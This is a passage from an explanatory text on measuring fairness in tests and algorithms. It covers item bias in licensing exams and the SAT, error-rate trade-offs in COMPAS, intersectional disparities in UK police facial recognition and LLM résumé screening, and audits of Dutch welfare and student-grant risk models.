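An Illinois lawsuit led to a much simpler rule. In 1976 the Golden Rule insurance company sued ETS and the director of the state's insurance department over the licensing exam for insurance agents. The company complained that the exam was unfairly discriminatory and unrelated to the job (Education Week, 1984). In a 1984 settlement, ETS agreed to give priority, within each content area, to questions that at least 40% of each racial group answered correctly and on which Black and white candidates' rates of correct answers differed by no more than 15 percentage points.

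A supporter of the agreement told Education Week that there was no plausible reason to use a question with a large racial gap when another of the same content and difficulty had a small one. Critics of neutral lending criteria make the same argument about two models that predict repayment equally well. However, it is hard to show that two questions are equally good.

The rule looked at raw gaps, so it could not tell DIF from a difference in ability. Return to the item that 40% of low-ability people and 80% of high-ability people answer correctly. Compare it with a vaguer item that 55% and 65% answer correctly:

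| | Reference group | Focal group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper item (40% and 80%) | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Vaguer item (55% and 65%) | 60% | 57.5% | 2.5 points |

Neither item has DIF, and they are equally hard for the reference group. But a test developer who wanted small score gaps between groups would choose the vaguer item, which is much worse at distinguishing people who know the subject from those who don't. When a researcher later assembled tests by the Golden Rule procedures, Black and white candidates' average scores moved closer together, but the tests became less reliable and predicted outcomes less well.

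In 1987 the president of ETS, Gregory Anrig, said publicly that the settlement had been a mistake. Golden Rule's side continued to defend the approach, including in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989), a law-review article on the case co-written by Shapiro, who had been the company's consultant. The word "unnecessary" is important because a developer who also compared how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones could choose questions with smaller racial gaps and still have a test that separates candidates nearly as well. The Illinois Department of Insurance still reports licensing exam results by ethnicity and gender, in a 2025 file named after the case.

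### Freedle's findings on the SAT

In a 2003 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, Roy Freedle, a former ETS researcher, compared Black and white students with the same overall SAT scores and found that Black students tended to do worse on easy verbal questions and better on hard ones. He argued that this was because easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary more between communities, while hard questions use rarer words that students learn mainly at school. He proposed reporting a second score based only on the hard questions, which he said would raise many Black students' scores substantially.

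Researchers at ETS and the College Board, which owns the SAT, objected strongly. Neil Dorans of ETS argued that Freedle had used old data and mishandled questions that students left blank. Guessing was another problem, because if a multiple-choice question is so hard that nearly everyone guesses, both groups will get about the same share right, whatever they know. A test made up only of such questions would also be a poor measure for weaker students of any race.

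In 2010 Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson repeated the analysis with SAT forms from the 1990s and students at the University of California. They again found that the difficulty of verbal questions was related to DIF between Black and white students. The pattern therefore seems to have been real in the tests of that period, though the SAT has changed a good deal since then. It doesn't establish that Freedle's explanation was correct or that his revised score would have been fairer.

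### Matching on a biased score

Matching people on total score guarantees part of the pattern. If every item counts equally, people with the same total answered the same number of items correctly. So if Black students do worse on some items than white students with the same total, they must do better on others. This method can find items that are unusual for the test, but it can't show whether the whole test underestimates one group.

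Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five items. The table's numbers are in log-odds, and a positive number means that an item is easier for the focal group than for equally able people in the reference group.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in focal group's estimated average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | None |
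| Estimates if item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Items 1 to 3 are fair, and items 4 and 5 favor the focal group. If the tester wrongly assumes that item 5 is fair, the three fair items appear biased against the focal group and the group appears more able than it is. Both rows predict the same answers, so no amount of data from this test can show which is right.

To choose better anchors, testers can drop flagged items from the matching score and repeat the analysis, or assume that the typical item is fair. In the example, the median difference is zero, so the second approach gives the right answer. It would fail if most items had DIF in the same direction. If all five items were 0.8 harder for the focal group, the tester would conclude that the items were fair and the group was less able.

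This problem can be worse for a predictive model than for an exam. An exam has many items to compare with one another, but a model that predicts rearrest has only one label, so researchers need outside evidence to separate differences in offending from differences in policing.

### Equal measurement and equal prediction

Employers and universities often judge a test by whether the same score predicts the same performance in every group. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that a test of a single ability with no differential item functioning (DIF) will generally fail this standard when the groups differ in average ability.

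Suppose that a test measures ability in the same way in both groups, with some random error, and that job performance depends only on ability. Let r be the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability, and suppose that it is the same in both groups. If μ is a group's average ability, the best prediction of performance for someone with score x is

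rx + (1 − r)μ.

With a reliability of 0.8 and group averages of 60 and 50, someone who scores 55 has a predicted performance of

- 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 in the first group, and
- 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 in the second.

Any single test score is partly luck, so the best prediction of a person's ability moves the score toward their group's average. If an employer used one formula for everyone, it would underestimate the group with the higher average and overestimate the other, even though the test measures ability the same way in both. For the same score to predict the same ability in both groups, the test would have to measure ability differently in each. This conflict between equal measurement and equal prediction disappears if the groups have the same average ability or the test has no error.

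An employer that finds equal predictions in two groups hasn't shown that its test is free of differential item functioning (DIF). If the groups differ in average ability, equal predictions may even be a sign of DIF. Fairness standards based on error rates can conflict with one another in a similar way.

### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, extend DIF from exam items to algorithms. They replace the answer with the algorithm's decision, D, and ability with a "fair attribute", W, meaning one or more facts that justify the decision. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning if

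P(D = 1 | W, G = a) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, G = b).

In other words, people who are alike in the respects that should matter have different chances of getting the decision. Analysts can check for this with the Mantel-Haenszel method or logistic regression, and can distinguish a uniform advantage from one that varies with W.

Suk and Han tried this on a model that recommends which children should repeat kindergarten. They trained it on data from 11,532 American pupils in a survey that began in 1998. Its 60 inputs included gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, so it was not neutral. Their fair attribute combined the children's scores in reading, math and general knowledge. They then varied the predicted probability at which the model recommended repeating the year.

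Suk and Han found that the share of children held back differed between groups at every cut-off they tried, from 0.25 to 0.50. Among children with similar test scores, they found differences by gender, race and ethnicity at cut-offs up to 0.40 but generally not at higher ones. They conclude that a cut-off above 0.40 can make the model free of differential functioning. That seems too strong, because a higher cut-off holds back fewer children and so leaves less data for detecting a difference. The absence of a significant result is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Suk and Han also note that a flagged algorithm is only potentially unfair.

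The result also depends on which attribute the analyst treats as fair and matches people on. In the care-cost case, matching Black and white patients on predicted cost would show no difference in who qualified automatically for extra care, but matching them on chronic conditions would show one. The analyst can't use statistics to decide which attribute is right, and also needs a measure of that attribute that works the same way in both groups.

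### Benchmark questions in different languages

AI developers also rely on exams called benchmarks, which they often translate to compare how well models work in different languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined whether questions stay equally difficult when translated. They gave about 100 language models grade-school math problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven.

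Their main analysis measures whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty in each language. It doesn't match models on ability, so it is not a DIF test. The math problems scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). How well the questions separated strong models from weak ones was much less stable across languages, at about 0.18.

In a separate analysis, Dhar and colleagues tested for differential item functioning (DIF) in difficulty, treating each language version as a group and English as the reference. They used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. On average across languages, 48% of the remaining math problems and 32% of the remaining general-knowledge questions became significantly harder or easier relative to the anchors. For general knowledge, the figure ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. These percentages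 would be lower if the anchors were included, and they depend on the assumption that the anchors kept the same difficulty in translation.

The study compares versions of an exam, not groups of people, but it still shows how a neutral score can mislead. If a model does worse in Swahili than in English, it may handle Swahili less well, the translation may have made some questions harder, or both may be true. Dhar and colleagues recommend checking questions individually and retranslating or removing those whose difficulty changes in translation. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so stronger ones might give different results.

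## Error rates across groups and their intersections

Equal error rates can conflict with other standards of fairness, much as equal measurement conflicts with equal prediction. Even if a risk score means the same thing in every group and the same cut-off applies to everyone, the score can wrongly flag a much larger share of one group than of another.

### One cut-off, different errors

Suppose a court uses a risk score on two groups of 100 defendants, A and B. The score puts each defendant's chance of reoffending at either 20% or 60%, and the court treats anyone rated above 50% as high-risk. The score is calibrated in both groups, so 60% of the people rated at 60% reoffend, as do 20% of those rated at 20%. More people in group A than in group B are rated at 60%.

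| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at 60% | 75 people, of whom 45 reoffend | 25 people, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated at 20% | 25 people, of whom 5 reoffend | 75 people, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

The court treats defendants with the same rating the same way and never considers their group. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label, and among people who will reoffend, those in group B are five times as likely as those in group A to avoid it.

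A different score might narrow these gaps, but it would have to give up something else. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where

- p is the base rate,
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome,
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, and
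- FPR is the false positive rate.

The formula follows from counting people. If a group has 1,000 defendants and a base rate of 50%, 500 of them will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.3, the model flags 350 of those 500. With a PPV of 0.6, those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%. If the base rate is 20% and the PPV and FNR stay the same, the model flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and about 93 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of about 12%.

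Two groups with different base rates therefore can't match on all three of PPV, FNR and FPR. The one useful exception is a model whose flags are always right, which has an FPR of zero in every group. The welfare office's model in the first section had the same FPR and FNR across groups, so its flags had to be less reliable in the group with fewer serious errors.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out these results during a dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was calibrated.

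Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reanalyzed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. With a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, those base rates alone would produce false positive rates of about 49% and 30%. A large gap in false positive rates remained when the cut-off for "high-risk" was raised to 7 on a ten-point scale from ProPublica's 4, which some critics had called too low. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a calibrated score can't also have the same average for both groups' non-reoffenders and the same average for both groups' reoffenders.

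The effect of a gap in false positive rates depends on what a high rating leads to. Suppose a high rating adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rates are 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentence would then be a little over two months longer for Black defendants (12 months times the 19-point gap). If a high rating instead leads to extra help, as in some probation programs, the same gap may favor the group with the higher false positive rate.

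The formula holds for any label, including a biased one. COMPAS predicts arrests, so policing may account for part of the difference between 51% and 39%, and the calibration Northpointe's defenders cited is calibration to arrests.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates. In his example, everyone carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a chance above 50%. The program does not seem to wrong anyone. But if the people are divided between two rooms, and one room happens to have more coins with a high chance of heads, the program's error rates will usually differ between the rooms.

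A group's error rate can improve even when nobody is treated better. If police in the court example start arresting members of group A for trivial offenses, a hundred more people might come before the court, all rated at a 20% risk of reoffending. The court flags none of them, and 80 will not reoffend. The false positive rate in group A then drops from 60% to 23% (30 of 130), although the court is no more lenient and the police are harsher. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of inframarginality. An error rate depends on the risks of everyone in the group, including people so far from the cut-off that no reasonable change in policy would affect them.

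This is a strong argument against treating equal error rates as the definition of fairness. It is weaker as a defense of any particular model, because a model has to estimate people's risk from limited information. A bank that gave every applicant in a neighborhood the neighborhood's average default rate would have a calibrated score, but it would still turn away careful borrowers it could have identified by checking their income. If the bank had poorer information about one group, it would wrongly reject that group's good borrowers more often. A gap in error rates is a reason to check for this. Even when base rates explain the whole gap, the additional people who are wrongly flagged as a result have done nothing to deserve it, and Hellman's concern about compounding injustice applies if an earlier injustice raised the base rate.

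The court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group. It would then have to look at group membership, and it would treat two people with the same risk differently.

### Groups that separate checks miss

Checks by race and by sex can both come out perfectly while a model excludes whole groups of people. Suppose a system accepts all the men of group A and all the women of group B, and nobody else. With 100 people in each cell, the acceptance rates are:

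| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Group B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for sex and 1.0 for group, but zero between the cells that combine sex and group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu, 2018) uses an example of this kind. A developer who corrected a model for race and then for sex could produce this pattern by accident.

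An American court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), in which five Black women challenged a seniority system that laid off the most recent hires first. Length of service is a non-demographic criterion, but General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The district court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another lawsuit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race.

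*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) used the case to introduce the idea of intersectionality. Crenshaw argued that the court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so it protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. Sometimes it does match, but sometimes the two disadvantages add up, and sometimes Black women face a disadvantage that neither white women nor Black men share. By contrast, a federal appeals court accepted in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women.

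To tell which of Crenshaw's patterns is present, an auditor needs the error rates for each combination of race and sex, not just the averages for each race and each sex.

### Face recognition

In computer science, the best-known study of such combinations is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs are long out of date. Unlike studies of face comparison, *Gender Shades* also doesn't test the neutral-categories proposal, because the programs' output was a demographic category.

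Base rates also don't explain well why false matches in face comparison are more common in some groups. The base rate in a face search is how often the person in the photograph is in the database. Testers can set this rate themselves, and it doesn't affect how similar an algorithm rates two strangers' faces. If the algorithm falsely matches strangers more often in one group, the fault is probably in how it measures similarity.

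NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2019 that most of the facial recognition algorithms it tested had different error rates for different demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women and 0.025% of pairs of Black men, which were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men. The association, which represents security companies, stresses that these rates are all small and that the weakest algorithms in the test were less likely to reach the market.

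NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, explains that false negatives and false positives have different causes. False negatives, where the algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height will photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. They arise when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another, possibly because its training data included too few people from the first group. To compare algorithms, NIST gives each one a single threshold that allows 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures the false match rate among people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

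Even a very low false match rate can produce many false matches when a search makes millions of comparisons. If every comparison had a 3 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a search through 19 million photographs would produce about 570 false matches. Some search software works differently, so NIST says it needs separate tests.

### The UK police search tool

British police have a database of about that size, and the government published a test of its search software in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated version 5.5 of a program made by Cognitec, which officers use to compare an image of an unknown suspect with custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the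 database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false.

Officers can set a threshold that a match has to exceed before the program returns it. The table shows the share of searches for an absent person that returned a false match. The last column shows the share of searches for a present person that returned the right match.

| Person in the image | False match at 0.75 | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.85 | False match at 0.90 | Correct match at 0.90 |
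|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Black men | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Asian men | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rates were 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Nearly all of the false matches among Black people came from searches for women, so the overall rate for Black people greatly overstates the rate for Black men. The rate for Black women was about twenty times the sum of the rates for white women and Black men, so this is a case of Crenshaw's third pattern. The rate for Black women is based on only 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts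 the true rate between about 5% and 15%, still far above the rate for Black men.

Which group is served worst also depends on the kind of error. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the program failed to return the right person in 17% of searches for Black men, compared with about 10% for white men. Police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match does not always benefit the person it fails to identify.

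A false match harms someone in the database rather than the person in the image, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would come up as the top false match if the demographics of the people in the images matched police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 9% of the top false matches but 1% of arrests, while White men would make up 29% of the false matches but 69% of arrests. The laboratory adds that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

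Raising the threshold removes the racial gap in false matches but gives the police fewer possible leads. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Some of the lost matches must have been false, so the police lost fewer useful leads than the drop suggests.

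The government has declined to say which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is present. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The Home Office relies on people to catch the mistakes. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at every match and find other evidence before acting on it. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

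Newer software may remove most of the problem. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Grother, a scientist at NIST, lists the use of old algorithms as a separate risk. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm made no mistakes for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. At a much stricter threshold, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

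A more accurate instrument can therefore close a gap that no change in the output category would have affected. But the test used clear photographs of the same 401 volunteers. The police inspectors found officers searching with blurred images and images of several faces, which are unlikely to produce perfect results.

### Language models that score résumés

A program that rates applicants as "qualified" also has a neutral output, and companies, including the software company Workday, already face lawsuits over such tools. Researchers usually test language models by submitting the same résumé under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method. Since a name often suggests both race and sex, these experiments are well suited to studying combinations of the two.

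*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) calculated impact ratios for several general-purpose models. Differences by sex were smaller than differences by race. When groups were defined by both race and sex, all of these models fell below the four-fifths threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest ratios, at 0.62. Match Score, a specialized hiring model, stayed above 0.90 and was also more accurate. Eightfold, which makes Match Score, ran the study, so the comparison needs independent replication.

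Other studies disagree about which groups are disadvantaged. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, and found they usually favored men's names over women's and white names over Black ones. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had chat models score about 361,000 résumés and found that women scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower. The two studies conflict on sex, but Black men did badly in both. In the second study, an audit by sex alone would have found a bias in favor of women but missed that it did not affect all men equally.

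*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared copies of résumés with and without names, and found that whether a name raised or lowered the score depended on the model and the job. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job a lower score whenever the résumé had a name, for men's and women's names and for Black, Hispanic and white names alike. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none. A DeepSeek model raised the score of the same résumé only for women's names. Penalizing every name is odd, but it isn't a disparity between groups, so a nameless copy is a poor baseline by itself. The paper also warns that a model may treat all groups alike merely because it can't tell a good résumé from a bad one.

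Combining attributes does not always reveal something new. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) asked six models to play job-seekers of different races and sexes and rate their interest in job ads on a ten-point scale. When an ad used subtly exclusionary language, the Black personas gave the lowest scores, but the averages for women and men were almost identical, at 6.80 and 6.78. The researchers found no evidence that sex changed the effect of race. This result doesn't contradict the findings about Black men's résumés, because it measures job-seekers' interest rather than recruiters' judgment.

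These experiments can't support a general rule such as "language models favor women", and most of the models they tested are more than a year old. An employer who wants to know how a screening tool treats older Black women has to test it with that group for the specific job.

### Searching for badly treated subgroups

Testing every group soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and disability status (yes or no) combine into 80 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average only 12.5 people per group.

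Kearns and colleagues proposed an automated search instead. The auditor chooses a family of subgroups that simple rules on the protected attributes can describe, then looks for the one with the largest violation. For false positives, the model passes if every subgroup g in the family satisfies

|FPR(g) − FPR| × P(in g, and without the predicted trait) ≤ γ,

where FPR is the rate for everyone and γ is a tolerance that the auditor picks. In practice the auditor trains a second model to predict, from the protected attributes, where the first model's false alarms concentrate. If the audit finds a bad subgroup, the developer retrains the first model with a penalty for errors on it, and the two steps repeat until the audit comes back clean.

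Multiplying each gap by the size of the subgroup keeps the audit from flagging chance results in tiny subgroups, but it also discounts real harm to small minorities. A 40-point gap that affects 1% of people counts the same as a 4-point gap that affects 10%. Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the worst subgroup can be computationally intractable, although ordinary learning methods often do well enough. An audit that finds no large gaps covers only the chosen family of subgroups and the data tested. When Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, the errors fell on different groups in a live trial.

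Multicalibration is the corresponding remedy for scores. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen family, so that a 30% risk means about 30% for older Black women as well as for the population. The method works as follows:

1. Look for a subgroup and a score at which the average outcome differs noticeably from the score.
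2. Move the scores of those people toward the outcome.
3. Repeat until no such subgroup is left.

Each correction makes the predictions more accurate on average, so the process has to end. Unlike many fairness remedies, it need not reduce accuracy. It can reveal when a score is right on average for women and for Black people but wrong for Black women. But Chouldechova's formula still applies. If the subgroups have different base rates, a multicalibrated score with one cut-off will generally still have unequal error rates. And if the labels are biased, the score will match the biased labels in every subgroup.

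### How little small cells can show

Every one of these methods needs enough people. Suppose a model wrongly flags 6 of the 30 older Black women in a test, a rate of 20%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 246 people without the predicted trait, and so a larger group overall.

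Small groups can also make a fair model look unfair. If a model selects half of every group, and an auditor compares eight groups of 100 people each, the lowest selection rate divided by the highest will typically be about 0.75 by chance, which is below four-fifths. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be about 0.91. Any study that reports the lowest ratio among many combinations has this problem to some degree and needs to include a margin of error. An auditor can make the estimates more stable by adjusting each small group's rate toward the averages for its race and sex, but this would understate the kind of effect the UK test found for Black women.

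Crenshaw describes how a plaintiff lost because of the same difficulty in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. Moore, a Black woman, alleged that the company discriminated in promotions, and had figures showing a significant gap between men and women. Because she had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman, the courts would not let her represent all the women at the company, so she could rely only on the figures for Black women. The appeals court observed that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected share, and refused to find a disparate impact.

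## What audits of neutral systems have found

The National Physical Laboratory knew the sex and ethnicity of its volunteers, but an organization that runs a neutral system often lacks that information about the people it judges.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Linking the system's records to official statistics usually gives the most reliable answer. After journalists reported that its fraud checks fell mostly on students with a migration background, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, sent records on more than 300,000 students to the national statistics office, which has data on where people and their parents were born. To protect privacy, the office returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, analyzed the totals in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias",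 2024).

The totals covered every grant recipient in the years studied, so they had no sampling error. But linked statistics can show bias only against groups that the office tracks. The Dutch office does not track people whose grandparents were migrants, so these students counted as Dutch, and the audit could not have detected a bias against them.

Without such a partner, auditors can estimate group membership from names and addresses, which statisticians call imputation. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and that a certain neighborhood is home to 10% of all members of group B but only 2% of everyone else. For someone with that name and address, the odds of belonging to group B are

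(60 / 40) × (10 / 2) = 7.5,

or a probability of about 88%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live.

Wrong guesses about group membership distort comparisons of outcomes, just as they distort tests for proxies. If a bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the auditor will see approval rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Imputation can also exaggerate a gap. If it mostly misses members of group B who live in rich neighborhoods and get loans more easily, the members it does identify will have a lower approval rate than the group as a whole.

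Early evidence about DUO was indirect in this way. According to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*, the ministry admitted that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname", or from neighborhoods with many migrants, were more likely to get a home visit. When the linked statistics arrived, the education minister wrote in a letter quoted by Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) that the bias seemed even stronger than people had thought. The two investigations used different methods, so the difference between their results only roughly indicates what imputation missed.

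Auditors can avoid the problem by writing the inputs themselves, as in the résumé experiments. They change one signal, such as a name, and hold everything else constant. This measures how the system responds to that signal, but auditors cannot learn from it how many real applicants the system has harmed.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, tried to do without group data altogether. Their tool sorts people into clusters:

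1. It starts with everyone in a single cluster.
2. It finds the cluster whose members' outcomes vary the most and splits it in two, using their other characteristics.
3. It repeats this until another split would make the clusters too small.
4. It checks the differences between clusters on a fifth of the records, which it did not use for the sorting.

In DUO's 2014 records, the tool found three clusters, in which DUO had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high-risk. Using the official totals, the researchers estimated that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European migration background.

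This result is less impressive than it looks because the tool sorted students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to score them, so it was almost bound to find which kinds of students had high scores. The clusters alone could not show that these students were more likely to come from migrant families. The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit with a different minimum cluster size, the highest-risk cluster had 27,196 students instead of 35,042. Holstege and colleagues seem right to describe the tool as a starting point for human experts.

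### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors.

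The city followed the neutral-categories proposal closely. Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postal codes. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. The output label was also neutral. Any application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

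The model was trained on labels from about 3,400 past investigations, and city staff admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The sample was also very unusual, because more than half of the cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The investigative newsroom behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* obtained the model and persuaded the city to run the journalists' tests on its confidential records. These are the results for the original model:

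| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |

If avoiding investigation is the good outcome, the impact ratio is about 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold. Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But a smaller share of the flags was wrong for non-Dutch applicants (a third) than for Dutch applicants (two-fifths).

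Chouldechova's formula explains how this can happen when base rates differ. Judging by the figures, reviewers considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. A defender of Smart Check could therefore cite the false discovery rate to deny that the model was biased against migrants, but that defense depends on the reviewers' judgments. If reviewers were quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch person's file, they confirmed some flags wrongly, and the real false discovery rate for this group was higher than 33%.

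The city chose to judge the model by the last measure in the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The gap looked smaller by their measure than by the false positive rate, with non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as likely to be in the wrongly flagged group. Even so, the model failed. In a test on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

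### Reweighting the model and trying it out

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labeled "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western one, 60 of them with that label. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 50. A standard formula divides the expected number by the actual number to get the weight of each case:

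| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
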